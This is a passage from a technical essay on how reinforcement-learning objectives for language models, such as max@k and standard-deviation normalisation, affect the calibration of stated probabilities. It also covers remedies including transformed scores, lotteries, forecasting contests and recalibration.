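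Much of the improvement came from correcting a general bias in the forecasts. Only 28.5% of the questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained model did. Squared error fell by 10% for the log-trained model, and in a statistical breakdown, about 6 percentage points of that came from less bias and under 3 from less random noise. The fall in ECE therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training made extreme forecasts more moderate.

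The untrained model's samples also didn't scatter much. Taking the median of five forecasts per question lowered its ECE only from 0.110 to 0.107 and its squared error from 0.186 to 0.179. If the forecasts had scattered widely in both directions, as is typical of max@k, taking the median would probably have improved both scores more.

The experiment used one base model, which OpenAI had already post-trained, and one kind of question. It shows that reinforcement learning on an averaged proper score can improve calibration, but it did not test max@k, which keeps only the best score, or division by the standard deviation.

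Reinforcement learning can also preserve the calibration of a model's sampling probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among listed options. If the reward depended only on whether the choice was right, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the option most likely to be right. *SanSi* instead subtracts from each reward the probability the model gave to the option it sampled. If two options are right 70% and 30% of the time and the model samples them at those rates, both earn zero on average, so neither gains probability. If the model samples the first option 90% of the time, that option averages −0.2 and the second +0.2, which pushes the model back toward 70% and 30%.

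In three pairs of runs, this method gave expected calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about the same.

### The conditions that the best-sample explanation needs

Max@k can exaggerate a stated probability in the way derived earlier only if the stated probability affects the reward. It doesn't when training rewards only whether an answer is right or wrong, even if the program optimizes pass@k. Optimizing pass@k could then affect stated confidence only as a side effect.

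Best-sample training can explain the calibration loss only if the program also rewards the maximum over several samples. Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all rewarded each response separately and still found overconfidence under right-or-wrong rewards, so overconfidence can arise without best-sample training. Calibration improved greatly when they added a suitable scoring term and kept averaging over samples. These results don't show whether using the maximum of the same rewards instead of the average would have undone the improvement.

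Timing also counts against max@k as a cause of the calibration loss. Takashiro and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Tang and colleagues with first proposing reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k for language models. OpenAI reported GPT-4's calibration loss two years earlier. Developers had used best-of-n selection before then, but mostly with reward models or checkers rather than scores for probability forecasts.

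How max@k distorts confidence depends on whether the samples share an outcome. Most evidence of overconfidence concerns a model's own answers, where max@k favors confidence at or above the chance of being right, not underconfidence. But Michael and colleagues found that all the models except the smallest were underconfident on the two easiest question sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension, and overconfident on hard ones. On the hardest version of the life-expectancy questions, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

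Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty would make a model overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. Max@k alone would not produce the underconfidence. Neither would GRPO's standard-deviation step, which raises confidence further on problems the model usually solves.

It is harder to establish whether companies use max@k on graded rewards. The max@k methods of Walder and Karkhanis, Zhang and colleagues, and others accept graded rewards, but their published results come from research experiments on open models. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 selects the response with the highest reward-model score. That score is a graded reward, but it isn't a proper score for a forecast. Companies seldom publish the complete reward used to train a commercial model, so outsiders can't rule out other uses.

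On current evidence, max@k is a poor general explanation for overconfidence in language models. It is a much more plausible risk for forecasting models, whose developers do include a stated probability in the reward.

### Patterns that would identify the cause

The possible causes leave different patterns in a model's reported probabilities. The table shows the pattern for each cause, assuming that it acts alone and that training has had time to take effect.

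| Training objective | Forecasts of one shared event | Confidence in the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a proper score | Close to the belief | Close to the chance of being right |
| Max@k of a proper score | Scattered toward both 0 and 1 | Too high; near pass@k if all samples state one number |
| Proper score divided by the group's standard deviation | Clustered near 0 or 1, on the likelier side | Pushed up on problems usually solved and down on problems usually failed |
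| Right-or-wrong reward on answers | No direct pressure on the stated number | Often high, with a weak link to accuracy |
| Reward model that favors confidence | More extreme on whichever side the response asserts | High even for wrong answers |

Checking whether a model's confidence is near pass@k requires measuring pass@k too. If a model is right 30% of the time on a single try and at least once in eight tries 60% of the time, a reported confidence of 60% would point to best-of-eight training, while 95% would not. The match at 60% would still be only suggestive, because a model can be overconfident by that amount for other reasons.

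After right-or-wrong training, Damani and colleagues' model fits the fourth row. Its reported confidence was nearly 100% on everything, whether or not the answer was right. The training did not use a reward model that favored confidence, which could have produced the same numbers.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with max@k on a proper score. The closest is *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus a penalty, the average squared gap between each confidence and its answer's correctness (1 or 0). When a question has only one correct answer, that number is 1 if any of the three is right, as in pass@3. The penalty includes the confidences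 for wrong answers, so it doesn't reward exaggerated confidence the way taking the maximum score would.

On medical diagnosis, the ECE of the top answer was 0.01 with this reward and 0.16 without the squared-gap term. On a hard version of HotpotQA, the ECE with this reward was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and score its confidence. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to output confidences that add up to 1, even though the three answers included the right one only about 27% of the time. The top answer was right 19% of the time, and adding the ECE to that suggests an average confidence of about 50%. That is well above the 27% that max@3 would favor as a shared confidence, even though this reward did not keep only the best score.

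The same experiments offer limited support for the view that training for coverage reduces overconfidence. Without a reward for calibration, the top answer's ECE on medical diagnosis was 0.34 after single-answer training and 0.16 after training for several correct answers. However, a model that lists three answers may lower its confidence in each simply because it has to split the total among them.

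A direct test would start from a model like the log-trained one of Turtel and colleagues, so that any exaggeration would come from the new training rather than the starting model. It would need at least four runs, using $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, each with and without division by the standard deviation. All runs should use the same scoring rule and draw the same number of samples per question, say 16. Every sample should also use the same articles, because Ye and colleagues prove that a proper score rewards a forecasting agent both for finding better evidence and for turning evidence into better probabilities.

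They should also omit any penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that under max@k the effective strength of such a penalty depends on the task and on each response's reward, so the same nominal penalty would restrain the runs by different amounts.

The questions should include synthetic ones with known chances, and the researchers should draw about 100 reports for each after training. For events with a 70% chance, the theory predicts:

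- With $k = 1$ and no division, reports stay near 70%.
- With $k = 1$ and division, they move together toward 100%.
- With $k = 4$ and no division, about 22% of reports fall below 5% and 33% rise above 95%.

The run with both changes would show whether the two distortions add up or interfere. Events with a 50% chance also help distinguish the two distortions. On these events, dividing by the standard deviation does not push reports up or down on average, while max@4 at its optimum puts 55% of reports below 5% or above 95%. Training may not reach these figures, so runs with $k = 2$ and $k = 8$ would help show whether the scatter grows with $k$ as the formula predicts.

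A parallel set of runs should have the model answer questions and state its confidence, with a reward of correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness. At $k = 1$, confidence should match single-sample accuracy. At $k = 4$, it should rise toward pass@4 if the samples state similar numbers, and some reports should go higher if they don't. Another run could optimize pass@4 on correctness alone, with the model still stating a confidence that the reward ignores. If confidence rose there too, the cause would have to be a side effect of training on the answers.

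## Ways to reward the best sample and keep reports accurate

Rewarding the best of several samples keeps a model's answers varied, so a developer may want to keep doing it and still get accurate probabilities. The simplest way to do both is to change the score.

### Changing the score

Suppose a forecaster values a score $s$ at $u(s)$, and the designer knows $u$. The designer can pay $u^{-1}(S(q,y))$, where $S$ is a proper score with values in the range of $u$. The forecaster's expected value is then

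$$p\,u\big(u^{-1}(S(q,1))\big) + (1-p)\,u\big(u^{-1}(S(q,0))\big)$$
$$=\; p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0),$$

which is highest at $q = p$ because $S$ is proper. For example, a forecaster with $u(s) = e^{2s}$ and a belief of 0.70 reports about 0.93 under the Brier score. If the payment is half the natural logarithm of $2-(q-y)^2$, the forecaster values it at exactly $2-(q-y)^2$ and reports 0.70.

Liu and Saona, who credit this correction to a 2010 paper by Fang and colleagues, show that for a forecaster with exponential risk aversion, every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. They also look for the rule that most encourages costly research when payments must stay between fixed limits. One such rule pays the same for every report above the forecaster's starting belief, and the same for every report below it. A forecaster loses nothing by being honest under this rule, but reporting 75%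 pays the same as reporting 90% if both are above the starting belief. The rule that best rewards research may therefore fail to reveal the exact probability. Liu and Saona's results cover only risk aversion, but the two-line argument above also works for convex $u$.

In max@k training, the convexity comes from the other samples. If those samples forecast unrelated events, a developer can cancel the convexity by applying an increasing function $h$ to every score before taking the maximum. The same sample still wins. Let $M$ be the highest original score among the other samples. As a sample's original score $s$ increases, the group's expected maximum now rises at the rate $h'(s)\Pr(M<s)$. Choosing $h'(s) = 1/\Pr(M<s)$ makes that rate 1 at every score, so reporting honest probabilities is optimal again.

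With one rival whose Brier score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 0, this gives $h(s) = \ln(1+s)$. For a sample with a belief of 0.60, the best report is now 0.60 instead of 0.80. But the right $h$ depends on how well the rivals score, so the developer would have to keep re-estimating it as the model changes.

This correction fails when all the samples forecast the same event, because the value of a score then depends on the outcome. Replacing one proper rule with another doesn't help either, since the weight $w$ cancels and the reports scatter in the same way. Improper rules offer no escape. For any smooth score that rises with the report if the event happens and falls if it does not, let $g(x)$ be the logarithm of $-S'(x,0)/S'(x,1)$. Repeating the earlier derivation gives

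$$g(q) = \operatorname{logit} p + (k-1)\operatorname{logit} U,$$

provided that $g$ increases over the whole range of log-odds. For a proper rule, $g(q)$ is $\operatorname{logit} q$. The right side is the same for every score, so a new score only changes which number the model reports for the same random quantity.

A developer using $k = 8$ could replace the squared gap between report and outcome with its eighth power. For a belief of 70%, the share of reports below 5% falls from 37% to 4%, and the share above 95% falls from 43% to 6%. But the median report also falls, from 70% to 53%. The new score shrinks the differences between reports of different beliefs as much as it shrinks the noise, so a single report is no more informative than before.

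### Paying with a lottery

If the score lies between 0 and 1, a designer who doesn't know $u$ can use it as the chance of winning a fixed prize. As with right-or-wrong rewards, only two payments are possible, so the curvature of $u$ has no effect. The forecaster's expected value is linear in the expected score, so anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should report honestly.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives a simple way to run the lottery. The experimenter draws a random number and awards the prize if the forecaster's prediction error is below it. If the error is the squared gap between the report $q$ and the outcome $y$, and the number is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is $1-(q-y)^2$. A forecaster whose belief is 70% wins 79% of the time by reporting 70%, and about 71% of the time by reporting 99%. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, participants'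 reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

A developer could also give each sample in a rollout group its own lottery and reward the group if at least one sample wins. If the samples forecast unrelated events, honesty is optimal, because a sample's chance of making the difference is its own score times a fixed number. If they forecast the same event, they tend to lose together. The group fails with probability $(1-q)^{2k}$ if the event happens and $q^{2k}$ if it does not, assuming that every sample reports $q$. The best report then satisfies

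$$\operatorname{logit} q = \frac{\operatorname{logit} p}{2k-1}.$$

Varying the reports around the same average would increase the expected squared gap for both outcomes, so it is best for every sample to report the same number. This removes the scatter but pulls the reports toward one half. With a belief of 70%, the best report is 57% at $k = 2$ and 51% at $k = 8$. A reader who knew $k$ could recover the belief by multiplying the reported log-odds by $2k-1$, but at $k = 8$ this would also multiply any error in the reported log-odds by 15.

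Each sample must have its own random draw. If all the samples share one random number, the group wins exactly when its highest-scoring sample wins. The group's chance of winning then equals its highest score, so the objective is max@k again.

### Contests that reward honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery to make a contest with a single prize honest. For one event and $n$ forecasters, their event lottery works as follows:

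1. Score every forecaster with a proper rule whose values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Give each forecaster a starting chance of $1/n$.
3. Adjust that chance by $1/n$ times the difference between the forecaster's score and the mean score of the others.
4. Draw the winner using the adjusted chances.

The adjustments cancel, so the chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' mean score, so maximizing the expected score also maximizes the chance of winning. Dividing each score by the group's total would also make the chances add up to 1, but the total depends on the outcome, which would push reports toward the less likely outcome.

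Suppose three forecasters report 60%, 70% and 90% for an event with a true chance of 70%, and the scoring rule is one minus the squared gap.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29.7% | 43.0% | 33.7% |
| 70% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 34.2% |
| 90% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 32.2% |

Witkowski and colleagues prove that an honest report gives a forecaster a strictly higher average chance of winning the prize than any other report. This holds whatever the other forecasters report, even if the forecaster thinks a rival already knows the outcome. It also holds for several events, however closely related, if each forecaster's chance of the prize is the average of their chances on the separate events.

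The table also shows the method's weakness, since the three forecasters have nearly equal chances of winning. No forecaster's chance can exceed $2/n$, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. The method also can't use the log score, because that score has no lower bound.

Witkowski and colleagues propose a way to select the best forecaster more reliably: hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. But honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for forecasters who think that information about one event doesn't help predict the others.

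The number of events required can be large. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that, with $n$ forecasters, it grows in proportion to $n\log n$, improving on the earlier bound of $n^2\log n$. Their worst case has one perfect forecaster and $n-1$ who are always completely wrong. With 100 forecasters and 100 events, the perfect one wins two lotteries on average and each of the others wins about one. More than 80% of the time, at least one of the bad forecasters wins four or more.

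Frongillo and colleagues get a better rate by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. Their method, multiplicative weights, chooses forecaster $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta T_i}$, where $T_i$ is the forecaster's total score and $\eta$ is a small positive number. When $\eta$ is small, one question barely changes anyone's chance of winning, so a forecaster gains little by exaggerating. They prove that when $\eta$ is below one quarter, any report more than $4\eta$ from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

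The number of events needed now grows only with $\log n$, as it does for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. The proven bound is still large. With 100 forecasters, the formula requires about 166,000 events for a 95% chance of picking one whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best, though fewer may be enough in practice.

Neither method is much use to a developer who wants max@k training. In the event lottery, the adjustment is a sample's score minus the mean score of the others, which is the advantage RLOO already uses, so drawing a winner would only add noise to ordinary training on the average score. Multiplicative weights would also lose most of the emphasis on the best sample if the developer applied it to one question at a time. With $\eta = 0.05$, the best sample is at most 5% more likely to be chosen than the worst, yet the guarantee still allows reports to be off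 by 20 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no important contest has used either method, partly because organizers don't want to pick winners at random. Their alternative, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), doesn't use a random draw. To score a forecaster on one question, the organizer finds the peers who were most accurate on the other questions, averages their reports on this one, and measures the forecaster's squared distance from that average. In their example, an event with a 5% chance happens after a good forecaster reported 6%. The ordinary squared error is 0.88. If the best peers' average is 4%, the error under WOMAC is 0.0004.

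Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and on a government-funded forecasting program. WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on held-out questions better than ordinary squared errors did. But these tests used past data, so they couldn't measure whether forecasters would have reported more honestly under WOMAC. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but only for an idealized contest that scores reports against the true quantity, and under assumptions about what forecasters know. WOMAC also picks its winner deterministically, so it can't guarantee that an honest report is strictly better than every other report.

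Using WOMAC on a rollout group would reward a sample for agreeing with other samples from the same model, even if they all made the same mistake. The underlying idea could still help if a developer had a good independent estimate of each event's probability and scored reports against that estimate instead of the 0-or-1 outcome. Spreading out the samples' reports would then earn much less extra reward, even under max@k.

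### Scoring the answer and the confidence separately

When a model answers a question and states its confidence, a developer can apply the maximum to correctness alone and average the confidence score over all the samples. If each answer is right independently with chance $p$ and every sample states $q$, the expected reward is

$$1-(1-p)^k \;-\; \beta\,\big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the squared gap between confidence and correctness. Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, so the best report is $q = p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $k = 8$, the model should state 30%, whereas taking the maximum of the combined reward favors 94%. Varying the confidence would only lower the reward, so there is no reason for scatter either.

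The confidence score can still affect the answers through the term $p(1-p)$, which penalizes answers that are right about half the time. This penalty does no harm under ordinary training with $\beta = 1$. But pass@k levels off once at least one success is nearly certain, and the penalty can then outweigh the gain from greater accuracy.

With $k = 16$ and $\beta = 1$, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time and reports this honestly gets an expected reward of 0.787. If its success rate fell to 20% and it still reported honestly, the reward would rise to 0.812. Training would therefore make the model less accurate on this problem. With $k = 8$, this can also happen once $\beta$ is above about 1.1. To prevent this, a developer could use a smaller $\beta$, or apply the confidence score only to the words that state the confidence. The second option removes the direct incentive to change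 the answers, but updates to shared parameters could still change them.

Splitting the reward doesn't help a model whose only output is a forecast. The model gives no separate answer that the developer could reward by its best sample, so only the average proper score is left.

### Lowering $k$ late in training

A developer could instead train with a large $k$ first and finish with $k = 1$. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and $k = 1$ after that. The final model did as well on pass@1 as one trained with $k = 1$ throughout, and better on pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested. They measured success rates, not stated confidence, so the experiment supports using this schedule to keep answers varied but doesn't test whether it restores calibration.

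In theory, a last phase of training at $k = 1$ should make reports accurate again, because the best report is then the model's belief, whatever it reported before. This requires that the reward in that phase is a proper score and that training doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. But training can reinforce moderate reports only if the model still produces some. At the optimum for $k = 8$, when all samples are scored on the same outcome, only 3.5% of reports for a belief of 70% lie between 60% and 80%. A group of 16 samples contains at least one such report about 43% of the time, so recovery is possible but may be slow. The share of these reports rises to 8% at $k = 4$ and 24% at $k = 2$, which suggests lowering $k$ in stages.

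The last phase has to be long enough to correct small errors as well as large ones. Reports near the belief score almost as well as the belief itself, so the most extreme reports should disappear well before the remaining ones are accurate.

### Recovering the belief afterwards

If the model has already learned to scatter its forecasts, its belief may still be recoverable. At the shared-outcome optimum, the log-odds of the reports are spread symmetrically around $\operatorname{logit} p$, so the median report equals $p$. Someone who draws $m$ forecasts and takes their median gets an estimate with a standard error, in log-odds, of about

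$$\frac{2(k-1)}{\sqrt m}.$$

| $k$ | Standard error with 10 samples | With 100 samples | Samples needed for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 900 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4,900 |

A standard error of 0.2 in log-odds is about 4 percentage points when the belief is 70%. With a standard error of 1.4, one standard error either side of that belief spans 37% to 90%. Averaging the log-odds is slightly more precise than taking the median, but it fails if any report is exactly 0 or 1. If the model reports its number without reasoning first, a developer can read the probability the model assigns to each possible number and find the median without sampling error.

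The median report equals the belief only if training has reached the optimum. At $k = 8$, if 55% of the reports fall above the belief instead of 50%, the median shifts by about 1.4 in log-odds, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this. Such an imbalance is plausible because max@k corrects the mixture only weakly when $k$ is large.

When a model rates its own answers and every sample states the same number, one can try to invert the formula for the best common confidence:

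$$p = 1-(1-q)^{1/k}.$$

The inversion converts a reported 94% at $k = 8$ to a single-sample success rate of about 30%. But a model that rounds to whole percentages would report 100% for every success rate above about 48%, and no formula can recover the original rate from that report. The inversion also assumes that each sample is right or wrong independently of the others.

Recalibration on held-out outcomes needs none of these assumptions. The developer collects reports on questions that the model hasn't trained on, measures how often the events happened or the answers were right at each reported probability, and replaces each report with that frequency. With 100 questions at a given reported probability, the standard error of the frequency is at most 5 percentage points. The correction works only if new questions resemble the held-out ones.

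Recalibration works well if the model's reports are consistently too high. It works poorly if they are scattered, because a single report is then weak evidence of the model's belief. Suppose half of all events have a 30% chance, the other half have a 70% chance, and the model's belief is correct for each event. Recalibration turns a single report of 95% into about 50.5% after max@8 training, and into about 63% after max@2 training. Both corrected numbers are calibrated, but the first keeps almost none of the information in the model's belief. Taking the median of many samples before recalibrating would preserve more of it.
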